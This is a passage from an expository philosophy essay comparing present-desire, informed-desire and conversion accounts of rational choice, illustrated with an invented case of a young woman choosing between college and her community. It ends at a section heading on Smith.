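# Rational choice by present desires, informed desires or the desires of a changed self

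## What a theory of rational choice takes from a person's desires

A theory of rational choice is an account of how a person should choose between her options. Philosophers and economists mostly base such theories on what she believes and what she wants. The wants cause more trouble, because people want things out of ignorance, want what their upbringing taught them to want, and sometimes come out of a job, a marriage or a degree wanting different things than when they went in. So it matters which desires the theory counts.

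Philosophers have given three main answers. According to the present-desire account, a choice is rational if it best serves the desires the person has when choosing. This account goes back to David Hume, and Bernard Williams developed a related modern view. According to the informed-desire account, which Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed, a choice is rational if it serves what the person would want with full information and sound reasoning. The conversion account is about reasons. It holds that a person can have a reason that she could recognise only after a change in outlook, not by reasoning from her present desires.

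### Preference, utility and expected utility

A preference is a comparison. Someone who prefers tea to coffee considers tea more desirable or choice-worthy, which is roughly the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). Many economists instead use the word as shorthand for what a person in fact chooses, which makes it impossible to choose against one's own preferences. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, object that preferences in this sense also can't explain anything, because if "Rory prefers Bowie" only redescribes Rory's habit of putting on Bowie records, it can't be the reason for that habit. Most philosophers agree with them and treat a preference as a state of mind that leads to choices.

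A utility function assigns higher numbers to outcomes a person prefers. Jeremy Bentham and the other classical utilitarians used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness, but decision theorists today mostly use it to mean how much someone wants an outcome, whatever her reason for wanting it. If a person would rather give her money to charity than spend it on dinners, the gift has a higher utility for her, even if she would enjoy the dinners more.

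For choices under uncertainty the order of preference is not enough, and a walker with an umbrella, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, shows why. The chance of rain is 0.6. The walker gives 10 to being dry with free hands, 5 to being dry but lugging an umbrella, and 0 to getting wet. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the person performs the act:

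EU(A) = Σ P(o, given A) × U(o)

Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, their order is the same, but leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it. The utilities therefore have to represent how much more the walker wants one outcome than another.

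Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, worked out how to get that information from choices between gambles. If we set the utility of a person's worst outcome at 0 and her best at 10, an outcome has a utility of 8 when she finds it exactly as attractive as an 80 per cent chance of the best and a 20 per cent chance of the worst. The end points are conventional, like the freezing point of water on the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. We can multiply all her utilities by the same positive number, or add the same amount to each, and still describe her correctly.

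The orthodox rule is to use a person's utilities and probabilities to choose the act with the highest expected utility. It puts very few limits on what people may want. Decision theorists ask whether preferences are consistent, not whether they are worth having. They would fault someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, because she would pay a little for each swap and end up with her first drink and less money. They have no such objection to someone who consistently wants a narrow life.

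A theory of rational choice needs a utility function but doesn't specify which one. One candidate, u-now, represents a person's present desires. Another, u-informed, represents what she would want if she knew the facts and reasoned well. The third, u-after, is the utility function she will have once she has lived with the choice. Applying the same theory to different functions can lead to opposite choices.

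### Ruth's choice

In an invented case, Ruth is 20 and grew up in a community that teaches that women should not study. She can take up a college place or stay in the community. Each act is certain to lead to one kind of life, so its expected utility is the utility of that life. On a scale from 0 to 10, Ruth at 20 gives staying 8 and studying 3.

If someone then told her everything relevant about both lives, while her upbringing stayed the same, she would give staying 7 and studying 5. Ten years later, she would give staying 8 and studying 2 if she had stayed, or staying 1 and studying 9 if she had studied.

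| Standard | Staying | Studying | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| u-now (Ruth at 20) | 8 | 3 | Stay |
| u-informed, facts only (Ruth at 20, same upbringing) | 7 | 5 | Stay |
| u-after, if she stayed (Ruth at 30) | 8 | 2 | Stay |
| u-after, if she studied (Ruth at 30) | 1 | 9 | Study |

The facts move Ruth some way towards college without changing her mind. Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate this kind of change with two lottery tickets. You are indifferent between them until you learn that the left one is the winner, and then you want that one. They call this new preference derived, because it comes from a belief and a deeper preference, which they call fundamental. Here the fundamental preference is for a winning ticket, and you had it all along. Learning what college is like can shift Ruth's derived preferences. The jump to 1 and 9 looks different. Presumably some of what she wants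 for its own sake has changed, and a list of facts given to her at 20 would not have changed it.

"Facts only" is a restricted version of u-informed, and a defender of informed desires may well want more. Idealisation is the imagined improvement that turns actual desires into informed ones. It can include better reasoning and vivid imagination of each life as well as facts, and Brandt added what he called "cognitive psychotherapy". A fuller idealisation might produce different numbers for Ruth from those in the table.

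Using u-after doesn't give a single answer about what Ruth should do, because each path leads to a later self who approves of it. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, discusses the reverse case, in which someone considering marriage knows that she will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she doesn't. That person will regret either choice, whereas Ruth will be glad of either, so Ruth can't decide at 20 just by considering whether she will be glad at 30. She may also be unable to foresee that gladness if college is what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience, one that teaches a person what she could not have learned without it and also changes what she wants.

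### Comparing one self with another

Each row of the table compares two numbers that belong to the same self, and the recommendations depend only on those comparisons. Weighing one self's desires against another's requires the further assumption that strengths of desire are comparable across selves. Ruth's numbers are assigned on that assumption, so an 8 at age 20 stands for the same strength of desire as an 8 at age 30.

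Which option is rational can depend on which desires a theory counts. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Aneri, who has job offers from the police and from her council's conservation office. At present she assigns police work a utility of 3 and conservation 5. If she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and will then assign police work 10 and conservation 1. If she takes the conservation job, her values will stay the same. Pettigrew proposes that she take a weighted average of the utilities of her different selves. If past selves are left out, this means Aneri should join the police if her present self gets less than five sevenths of the weight.

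The same calculation favors change much less in Ruth's case. Staying scores 8 at both ages, so its average is 8 however she divides the weight. Studying scores 3 now and 9 later, so its average rises above 8 only if Ruth at 20 gets less than a sixth of the weight. The graduate scores staying at 1 and studying at 9. If we lower both scores by one point, to 0 and 8, studying can never have the higher average, and it ties only when Ruth at 20 gets no weight. Yet 0 and 8 describe the graduate's own preferences, taken alone, exactly as well as 1 and 9 do.

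It is hard to justify choosing one set of numbers over the other, a problem long familiar from comparisons between people. Two travellers can rank the same three holidays in the same order, and agree about every gamble between them, while one thinks the top choice wonderful and the other thinks it only the least bad. Their preferences don't reveal the difference. Pettigrew rejects the proposal to give everyone's worst outcome 0 and everyone's best outcome 10, using the case of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrible things that could happen. Each new horror becomes the bottom of Michael's scale and raises the other outcomes, so the utility of a lemon ice cream rises merely because he has imagined something worse.

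Pettigrew suggests that a later self can compare changes in how much she values her options. Ruth at 30, having studied, might judge that college has risen in her estimation by slightly more than the gap she once saw between staying and studying (six points against five, on her figures). Enough exact judgements of this kind would fix a common scale. Ruth could reasonably be asked to make them at 30, looking back over ten years, but it is harder to see how she could do so at 20, when she would have to guess what her later self would judge.

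### Rationality, reasons and well-being

"What should Ruth do?" can mean at least three things. It can be about what is rational for her to choose, what she has reason to do, or what would be good for her. Accounts of all three refer to desires, and it is easy to shift from one to another without noticing.

Rationality, in the sense closest to decision theory, is coherence among a person's attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* gives an example of incoherence in which someone intends to shop today, believes that she must get on her bike now to do so, and doesn't intend to get on her bike. Philosophers also call people irrational in a broader sense, for ignoring good reasons, as when someone plans to bet her life savings on a horse. They disagree about whether this second kind of criticism belongs under the same heading. In *Which Reasons?*, Fogal and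 Worsnip argue for keeping coherence and reasonableness deeply separate. Ruth's preference for staying may be coherent and still be open to criticism as unreasonable.

A reason, as the term is used here, is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not the person knows of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) borrows Judith Thomson's case of a light switch that, by a freak coincidence, will cause a flash next door and badly burn a neighbour if flipped. That fact seems to count strongly against flipping the switch, but someone who comes home and flips it is hardly irrational, since she had no way of knowing. Some philosophers avoid this gap between reasons and rationality by counting only facts within the person's reach as reasons. Others accept the gap and distinguish what she ought to do given all the facts from what she ought to do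 given what she knows.

Well-being is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. *Desire-Fulfilment theory* (Heathwood 2015) sets out one leading theory, which holds that what is good in itself for people is getting what they want. Well-being is also separate from reasons. If Ruth's mother were ill and needed her, Ruth might have a strong reason to stay even if staying were worse for Ruth.

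Heathwood argues, in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, that a desire-based theory of welfare doesn't commit one to a desire-based theory of reasons. One can hold that Ruth's life goes well when she gets what she wants, and that she has reason to make her life go well, while denying that her desires themselves give her reasons in the relevant way. On such a view, her reasons come from the value of a life that goes well. Ruth at 20 could then have a reason to provide for the desires she will have at 30, even if she doesn't care about them now and no amount of reflection would make her care. A desire-based theory of reasons excludes that, because it ties her reasons to her present desires or to those she would reach from them by sound deliberation.

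Bykvist asks what is prudent, meaning what is best for the person herself. One of Bykvist's conclusions is that how you would have felt about a life you never led has no bearing on what you prudentially ought to do. For Ruth, this removes the 1 that the graduate gives to staying and the 2 that the woman who stayed gives to college. If we also leave out what she thinks at 20, 8 for staying and 9 for studying remain, so prudence favours college by one point. This result is fragile because it depends entirely on the common scale. It also concerns Ruth's good, so it would not show that she is irrational if she stays.

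The separation also means that the conversion account needn't compete with the other two. Ruth may have a reason to study that she cannot see at 20, and it may still be rational for her, at 20, to stay. The present-desire and informed-desire accounts do compete, since both are standards of rational choice and they can disagree about the same act. The conversion account also differs from applying the expected-utility rule to u-after, because the figure of 9 would be the same whether a change in outlook let Ruth recognise something that was worth caring about all along or just gave her new tastes.

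These accounts face three problems. The first is oppression. Ruth may want to stay only because unjust conditions limited her options or taught her to expect less. *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (Pettigrew 2024) describes a similar case, in which a woman goes hungry so that her husband and children can eat more than they need, and defends doing so. The second is indeterminacy. Different ways of idealising Ruth's desires may lead to different ideal selves with different advice, and there may be no fact about which of them speaks for her. The third is manipulation. If Ruth's approval at 30 is enough to justify a choice, someone could change her desires by means that bypass her reasoning and then cite her approval as the justification. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2022) raises a similar worry about people who endorse a government's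 nudge afterwards only because the nudge led to a change in their values.

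## The case for judging choices by present desires

At 20, Ruth rates staying at 8 and studying at 3. On the present-desire account, those ratings settle what it is rational for her to do. Her upbringing explains why she has these desires, but that is no objection to acting on them.

The argument for this view goes back to David Hume, who thought that reasoning deals only in truth and falsehood. Desires, unlike beliefs, don't represent the world as being a certain way, so they can't be false, and Hume concluded that no desire is in itself contrary to reason. He applied this even to a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched. He was willing to call a desire unreasonable only if it rested on a mistake. *Irrational Desires* (Hubin, 1991) gives the example of someone who wants to wear a garlic necklace because he believes in vampires, where the fault lies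 in the belief.

Hubin defends a view close to Hume's but thinks that this argument for it fails. A gambler may know that each result is independent of the last, want only to win as much as possible, and still bet as though the results were connected. His betting is irrational even though none of his beliefs are, so people can be irrational in what they do as well as in what they believe. Hubin adds this to Hume's view and keeps the rest. On this view, we can criticise an action as a poor way of getting what someone wants, or a desire for getting in the way of her other desires. But if she wants something for its own sake, we can't show that the desire gives her no reason to act.

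Standard decision theory fits the view that choices should be judged by present desires, since it requires only that preferences be consistent. A person's choices between gambles also reveal the preferences she has at the time, so a decision theorist would ordinarily start from u-now, the utility function for her present desires.

### Parfit's three versions

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) calls the view the present-aim theory and distinguishes three versions of it. On the instrumental version, each of us has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil our present desires. Only desires for things wanted for their own sake count. If Parfit wants to join a library merely to meet a beautiful librarian, and someone introduces them, he has no unfulfilled desire left, even though he never joined. Stronger desires count for more, but an act that fulfils several weaker desires can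 be better than one that fulfils only the strongest.

The deliberative version replaces a person's actual desires with those she would have when acting if she knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and were free from distorting influences. It is therefore an informed-desire account, but it still concerns her desires at the moment of choice.

Parfit prefers the critical version, on which some desires are irrational in themselves and others may be rationally required. He imagines a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. He knows that it will hurt more and that he will mind the pain when Tuesday comes. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational because the day of the week is no reason for choosing the worse pain.

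Hubin replies that the man can't give a reason for his indifference to Tuesdays, but that nobody can give a reason for a basic desire. If he said that Tuesdays were special in some way, his indifference would rest on that belief and would no longer be basic. To call it arbitrary, we need a standard other than his own concerns, and we have to show that reason requires him to accept that standard. This reply is consistent, but Hubin has to allow that the man may have chosen rationally even though he will spend Tuesday in avoidable pain.

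Present desires needn't be selfish. Parfit was mainly arguing against the self-interest theory, on which it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. He describes choosing a painful death to save several other people. He knows all the facts, his life would have been well worth living, and he wants their survival more than his own. His choice is irrational on the self-interest theory but not on the present-aim theory, and most people would probably agree that it isn't irrational.

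### Williams's argument for internal reasons

In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams (1981) starts from the idea that a person has a reason to do something if it would serve one of her desires. He calls this the "sub-Humean" model, because Hume's own views were more complicated, and then corrects it.

Bernard Williams begins by widening what counts as a desire. A person's "subjective motivational set", or S, includes her desires, loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and dispositions to value some things over others. If her S contains nothing suitable to support an action, she has no internal reason to take it.

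The view must also be adjusted to allow for mistakes. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and believes that a bottle of petrol contains gin. Williams says the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, though he thinks he does. If he drank it, we could explain what he did, and he would be acting rationally relative to his false belief. Someone may also have a reason she doesn't know about, because she is ignorant of a fact that would move her.

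People discover their internal reasons by deliberating, which Williams understands broadly. Deliberation includes finding the means to an end, but also ordering two projects so that both can be done, deciding which of two conflicting things matters more, and settling what would make an entertaining evening. It also includes imagination, since someone who pictures an outcome more concretely may stop wanting it or start wanting something new. Williams later summed up the condition by saying that a person has a reason to do something only if there is a sound deliberative route to it from her subjective motivational set, or S.

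The next example is Owen Wingrave, the hero of a Henry James story that Benjamin Britten turned into an opera. Owen's family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no deliberation based on what he cares about would lead him to enlist. If his family learned this, they would still say he had a reason to enlist, and they would mean an external reason.

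Williams's argument against such reasons begins with the claim that if something is a reason for acting, someone could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain what he did. The family's supposed reason can't explain anything by itself, because it was there, if at all, while Owen had no motive to enlist. To act for it, he would have to come to believe in it. If he did, and the belief moved him, he would then care about family honour and so have an internal reason. The question is how he came to believe it. Moving speeches from his relatives might have persuaded him, but that wouldn't show that he had got anything right. A defender of external reasons needs Owen to have considered the matter correctly, which Williams takes to mean that he deliberated rationally. But deliberation has to start from something he already cared about. If it could have led him from there to enlisting,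 he had an internal reason all along. If it couldn't, rational deliberation can't have led him to the new belief.

Williams concludes that claims about external reasons are false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else. We can still be right to call a person cruel, selfish or imprudent. But once we admit that nothing in her S (her set of motivations) supports our advice, we can't also call her irrational for ignoring it, a charge Williams describes as "bluff".

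The step from considering a matter correctly to deliberating from existing motives is the most open to doubt. John McDowell rejects it, arguing that a person might come to see a reason rightly through something more like conversion. Williams admits that there are "no fixed boundaries" between rational thought and inspiration or conversion, and he thinks a good theory should preserve this vagueness. We therefore can't say exactly how far deliberation might change the motives Ruth has at 20.

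### Correcting a false belief

The petrol case divides the present-desire account into two versions, because the drinker should drink according to his own beliefs but not according to the facts. Hubin thinks that advice normally follows the facts. A friend who only wants to make money asks you whether to buy shares in Megamotors, and you know that they are about to crash. It would be perverse to tell her to buy because she believes they will rise. You base your advice on her aims and on the facts as you know them, which leaves her basic desire to make money unchanged.

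It is harder to explain why a mistake should discredit a desire when the person wants the thing for its own sake. Jian (2020), in *Misinformation, subjectivism, and the rational criticizability of desire*, points out that anyone who rejects such a desire is criticising its content, which followers of Hume aren't supposed to do. Parfit and David Enoch similarly ask why desires that take account of the liquid's toxicity should have more authority than desires that don't, if the toxicity isn't already a reason to avoid the liquid.

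David Sobel and Peter Railton answer that a desire based on a false picture doesn't show what the person favours. If you want an ice cream without knowing how it tastes, you may not like that ice cream as it really is. Jian accepts this answer for theories based on what people will like. It works less well for theories based on what motivates them, because the man with the petrol does want to fetch a glass of gin. Jian's own explanation is that the man's desire can't succeed. Sixteenth-century explorers who wanted to find the golden kingdom of El Dorado were also bound to fail, because it didn't exist. Desires aim at fulfilment, so a desire that nothing could fulfil is faulty by its own standard. Jian concludes that even Hume's followers accept one partly substantive rule about what to want.

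Whichever explanation is right, a defender of present desires who corrects Ruth's beliefs has to replace the figures 8 and 3 with 7 and 5. The defender then has to explain why correcting beliefs is allowed but other improvements are not. The best answer is probably that facts about college change what Ruth wants as a means but not what she wants for its own sake. But Williams goes further by allowing imagination to create new desires, and it isn't obvious where someone who follows him should stop.

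### Whose reasons and whose good

Part of the view's appeal is that the reasons it allows can move the people who have them. Owen's relatives can't appeal to anything he cares about, whereas the investor will listen as soon as she hears about the crash. Williams holds that a consideration must be able to move someone to be a reason for them at all. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, also bases rationality on desire but rejects this condition. Fehige argues that rationality is an ideal, and that failing to live up to it is bad for people but doesn't change the ideal. So one can hold a desire-based view without Williams's argument, but then needs some other support for it.

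Fehige draws this support from what it is for a life to go well. Sunshine does not benefit someone who gets nothing out of it and stays indifferent even when others draw her attention to it. A person's good has to engage her somehow, and Fehige argues that it consists in the fulfilment of her desires. Since it is rational for her to do what she believes is best for her, it is rational for her to do what she believes would best fulfil her desires.

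This argument supports a desire-based view more clearly than a present-desire one. Fehige roughly defines wanting something as being disposed to feel pleased at the thought of it when one pictures it fully, calmly and without interference. That definition already contains some idealisation. Fehige also lets past and future desires count, for simplicity. Someone who sides with Ruth's later self could therefore accept nearly all of the argument.

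The view also avoids judging a person's choices by other people's values. Fehige writes that it would be presumptuous for a theory of rationality to approve of collecting stamps but not coins. A harder case, from Elizabeth Anscombe, is a person who wants a saucer of mud but can't say what is good about having one. Richard Norman held that such a desire is unintelligible and gives no reason for acting. Hubin answers that if she really wants to hold a saucer of mud, she has a reason to do so, even if we can't understand her.

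Hubin is also unpersuaded by Brandt's proposal that a desire is irrational if it would not survive repeated, vivid awareness of the facts. Someone who wants tripe for dinner might stop wanting it if he kept picturing where tripe comes from. You might no longer want to spend your life with someone if you knew every thought that person had ever had. Neither possibility seems to show that you should change your plans. Hubin says the test is whether the facts should change the desire, and squeamishness can make people lose a desire when the facts give them no reason to. The investor, by contrast, should lose her desire for Megamotors shares, because buying them won't make her any money.

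### Defective desires without idealisation

People often want things that are bad for them, which is the usual reason for replacing actual desires with informed ones. Heathwood (2005) argues in *The Problem of Defective Desires* that the replacement is unnecessary. On the theory of welfare he defends, every satisfaction of a basic desire is good for a person in itself, and every frustration is bad for her in itself. Stronger desires count for more, and the value of her life is the sum of these goods and bads. A desire counts as satisfied only if she still has it when she gets what she wanted.

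Suppose you are thirsty and want to drink from a river, not knowing that it is polluted. Heathwood agrees that drinking would be bad for you, and the theory already implies this, because the illness would frustrate many more desires than the drink would satisfy. Over just the first few minutes, before you fall ill, the drink does make you better off. The same reasoning applies to someone who knows he needs to see the dentist but can't bear to go. Desires produced by advertising often vanish when the product arrives, and then getting it satisfies no desire. If the buyer is still pleased with it, and hasn't ruined himself to pay for it, Heathwood sees no reason to deny that he is better off.

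Heathwood grants that a man's life lacks achievement and excellence if he spends it all counting blades of grass, but denies that this lowers his welfare. We might well harm him by making him stop. Heathwood thinks that defective desires don't refute the theory, though he suspects it is false for a different reason, to do with desires about remote matters.

A defender of present desires can use only part of this. Heathwood adds up satisfactions over a whole life, so the desires you will have when you are ill count against drinking. The theory could even favour college for Ruth, by 9 to 8, although her first years away would count against going because she would still rather be at home. The present-desire account handles the river case easily if you now want not to be ill next week. If you don't care about next week, only your later desires can explain what is wrong with drinking, and the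 account leaves them out.

### Desires a person doesn't have yet

In *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, Shemmer (2019) describes a young hiker who jumps from rock to rock along a cliff without a rope. If he falls, he may be disabled, and he will curse his younger self for the rest of his life. Someone tells him this, and he replies that he couldn't care less. Does he have a reason to be careful?

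Parfit turned cases like this into a general challenge in *On What Matters* (2011). He argued that we surely have a reason now to avoid agony later, and that we would have it even if we didn't now care. Theories that base present reasons on present desires can't account for that. Lin (2017) calls these theories "presentist" in *Future Desires, the Agony Argument, and Subjectivism about Reasons*.

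One response is to count future desires too. Sobel proposes that if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to help bring it about. Shemmer finds this hard to justify. Sobel says that the principle serves a person's concerns, but whether her future concerns should count now is the very point in dispute. Adding that she will be the same person doesn't help. Your birthday in ten years will be yours too, and that is no reason to celebrate it today. The principle can also demand too much. If you will one day lose your intellectual interests and live for making money, it gives you a reason to start working towards that life now, even though it doesn't attract you at all.

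Sharon Street judges choices by present desires. She argues that nearly everyone has a reason to avoid future agony because nearly everyone now wants to avoid it, or at least cares about her future in general. According to Street, we then wrongly assume that an imaginary person who truly doesn't care has this reason too. Shemmer adds that someone who wants her life to go well, and thinks that this means getting what she will want, has a present reason to provide for her future desires. People can also adopt policies against temptation, such as never drinking more than two glasses of wine with friends. But such a policy is weak if its only merit is to save time and thought. If the evening's conversation turns to drinking policies, the drinker has plenty of time to reconsider and may act on her desire for a third glass.

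Shemmer argues that some policies deserve the protection that a constitution gives to certain laws. Temptation, anger and social pressure make people misjudge what they care about, and thinking longer doesn't help someone who starts with the wrong idea of what she cares about. For example, Ilya, who is 20, is about to drive around with friends for two weeks and expects them to urge him to go faster. He decides in advance to give great weight to the reasons he will have later and to discount what he seems to want under pressure. This policy applies even when he is wondering whether to drop it. His desire to speed still counts, but it has to be much stronger than usual to prevail, as a constitutional amendment needs more than a bare majority.

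This explains why it can be rational to resist a strong present urge for the sake of later years. It doesn't give Parfit what he asked for, because Ilya's policy gets its authority from what he really cares about now. If the hiker isn't mistaken about the cliff or himself, he still has no reason to be careful. Shemmer accepts that future reasons have authority only for some people, some of the time. Anyone who finds the hiker irrational must give up the present-desire account or add to it. Its defenders can call him reckless and think his friends should stop him, but they can't say his reasoning is mistaken.

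### What Ruth should do by her present desires

On this account, Ruth should stay, whether or not we correct her beliefs. Someone who insists that she has a reason to study, whatever she cares about, is like Owen Wingrave's family, who insist that he has a reason to join the army even though he has no desire to.

A defender can add that Ruth may well have some reason to study, even if she has a stronger reason not to. Perhaps she wants to look after sick children in the community, or to have money of her own, and hasn't noticed that college would help. A friend who points this out is appealing to Ruth's values, not imposing others. But these benefits are among the facts that raise studying from 3 to 5, which is still below the score for staying. Further deliberation might close the gap. A real Ruth would also want to find out whether she could study first and come home later, an option the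 case doesn't include.

Her contentment at 30 matters on this view only as far as she cares about it at 20, and either path would bring it.

Shemmer's point about pressure could matter more. Everyone around Ruth expects her to want to stay, and her desire to learn may be stronger than she can admit to herself. If so, the figures 8 and 3 misstate her present desires, and a defender of present desires would use the correct ones. But if her upbringing has really made her want to stay, the present-desire account gives no ground for calling her irrational for staying.

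## The case for judging choices by fully informed desires

When Ruth gives studying a 3, she is rating a life she knows little about. On the informed-desire account, her choice should depend instead on what she would want if she knew the facts and reasoned soundly.

Ignorance can lead people to want things that won't benefit them, or not to want things that would. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Someone else would love pineapple but has never tasted it and has no wish to.

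Noggle (1999) uses a series of cases in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* to show that it is hard to know where to stop correcting such mistakes. Cathy would like a cat but wrongly believes that she is allergic to them, so she needs a true belief. Dave is lonely and has never thought of getting a cat, so he needs information. Another person believes his friends when they say opera would enrich his life, but he won't want to go until he has heard some. Other people would need training to acquire a taste, or a different character. For example, someone too impatient to enjoy being a parent might find it rewarding if he became more patient. By this point it is unclear what counts as a correction. You might want a life of meditation if you became more spiritual, or an MBA if you became more worldly. We can't call either personality the right one unless we already have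 a view about which life is better.

Philosophers who defend informed desires disagree about how far to depart from a person's present desires. They also use informed desires to explain different things, including a person's good, her reasons and the rationality of her desires.

### Sidgwick's foreseen consequences

In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick starts from Thomas Hobbes's view that a man calls good whatever he desires, but argues that our desires show us only what seems good. People sometimes want champagne that they know will make them ill, because they foresee the illness without feeling it in advance, so it doesn't weaken their desire as much as it should. Something can also disappoint us when we get it, even if it has no bad effects. To find out what is desirable, Sidgwick asks what a person would want if she thought she could get it and had a perfect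 forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what having it would be like.

A person's good on the whole is what she would want now if she accurately foresaw and fully imagined the consequences of every course open to her. Sidgwick doesn't think it is enough that she won't regret her choice, because some choices change people's desires for the worse. A man might live until his death as a "contented pig" when he could have been something better. Likewise, Ruth's contentment at 30 wouldn't prove that she had chosen well. At 20, when she makes the choice, she has to compare both lives.

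Sidgwick thought this definition workable, and noted that it relies only on facts about what someone would want. But he preferred to say that a person's good is what she would want if her desires were in harmony with reason. The two definitions can give different results. Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays already knows that the pain will come and that he will mind it. If he could imagine it vividly and still not care, his desires would meet the first definition's condition but not the second's, since Sidgwick thought that rational people care equally about all the moments of their conscious lives.

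### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt replaced the perfect forecast with a psychological procedure. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that the procedure involves confronting a desire with relevant information, repeatedly, at a suitable time and as vividly as possible. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy, although he left out much of what real therapists do. The test applies to things a person wants for their own sake. A desire is irrational if it would not survive the procedure and rational otherwise, where "rational" means only "not irrational".

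In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper mentions a 20-year-old with an overwhelming desire to start smoking. She knows that at 60 she will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but that seems too far away to worry about. Before testing her desire, we have to find out whether she wants to smoke for its own sake. If she only wants to impress her friends, she may lose interest as soon as she learns that they dislike smoking. Suppose instead that she wants the smoking itself, because as a child she loved sitting with her grandfather while he smoked.

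She now gathers the facts about nicotine, lungs and cancer. Many times when she wants a cigarette, she pictures what the disease would do to her and how frightened she would be. She also reminds herself that what she loved was her grandfather's company, which smoking won't bring back. Piper describes much of Brandt's procedure as an attempt to undo childhood associations of this kind. Brandt wants any change to come from facts and logic alone, so nobody may tell her that smoking is disgusting, reward her for abstaining, put her into a relaxed state or sway her with a famous doctor's prestige. Her desire is irrational if it would fade under this procedure, whether or not she actually goes through it.

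Brandt accepted the surprising consequence that some desires are rational because people learned them so firmly in childhood that nothing can remove them. Sennett objects that the desires of a compulsive eater who knows the dangers would then be rational, as would those of an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his job, family and friends. We can't reply that they failed to appreciate the facts unless we have evidence for this besides their behaviour. Sennett suggests that desires are irrational if the facts would weaken them, rational if the facts would create or strengthen them, and neither if the facts would leave them unchanged.

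Hubin's example of the squeamish tripe-eater shows the opposite problem, that Brandt's test can reject a desire even when there is no good reason to give it up.

### Surviving the facts or recognising a good desire

Piper explains the problem with Brandt's account by comparing it with John Stuart Mill's view of pleasure. Mill held that the higher of two pleasures is the one that most people who know both prefer. This could mean that their preference makes it higher, which Piper calls the democratic interpretation, or that their experience allows them to recognise that it is higher, which is the elite interpretation. Brandt takes the democratic view of desires, on which a desire is rational because it survives his procedure. On the elite view, it would survive because the person recognises that it is rational.

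Brandt counts information as relevant to a desire if and only if it would affect the desire. Piper imagines someone who wants to drink himself into oblivion and reads in a medical journal what alcohol does to the liver. If his desire doesn't change, then by this test the condition of his liver is irrelevant to whether the desire is rational. Nobody can then criticise him for ignoring relevant information, however much he seems to be doing so.

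We can easily imagine almost any desire fading if someone worked on it hard enough. Brandt therefore said that a desire is irrational only if repeated exposure would actually diminish it. Piper replies that "actually" doesn't help, since Brandt is still talking about what would happen under imagined conditions. If he meant what will happen when people try the procedure, he would have to wait for the results and couldn't argue in advance, as he wants to, that benevolent desires are rational.

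On the elite interpretation, we could say that the drinker has failed to recognise a good reason to stop. But Piper points out that Brandt would then have to explain what makes a desire rational and how people can recognise it, and give up justifying everything by appeal to what people want. The facts would help us find out what was worth wanting, but our desires would no longer determine it. Brandt's approach avoids that conclusion, but it leaves him calling the drinker's desire rational.

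### Railton's adviser

Peter Railton turns the idealised self into an adviser. In his example, Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie and his surroundings and makes no mistakes about how to achieve his ends. We ask Lonnie-Plus what he would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's place. He would want himself to want clear liquids, so these are good for Lonnie.

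We should ask what Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, would want for Lonnie rather than for himself, because their situations differ. Lonnie-Plus has no desire for more information, for example, since he already has it all, but Lonnie could use some. Michael Smith makes the same point with a case adapted from Gary Watson. A squash player is so angry at losing that he wants to hit his opponent with his racket. A fully rational version of him would walk over and shake hands. But if the actual player goes near his opponent, he will hit him, so the rational version would want him to leave the court.

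Railton thinks clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances. The adviser wants him to drink them because of those facts, and the adviser's wishes don't themselves make things good. This seems right for dehydration, but it is harder to apply to a choice between two careers, where we can't tell which facts matter without asking which ones the adviser would care about.

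People can learn what is good for them without an adviser. Lonnie happens to buy a 7-Up, feels better, and over several trips comes to want clear drinks when he is ill. Railton warns that this kind of learning is unreliable. People may never have the experiences that would correct their desires, and they can learn from their culture to want things against their interests.

Railton's theory is about what is good for a person. If we used it to judge choices, Lonnie's choice of milk would fail. But Lonnie, like the person who flips Thomson's light switch, had no way of knowing that his choice would do harm.

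### Smith's claim that rational people would agree

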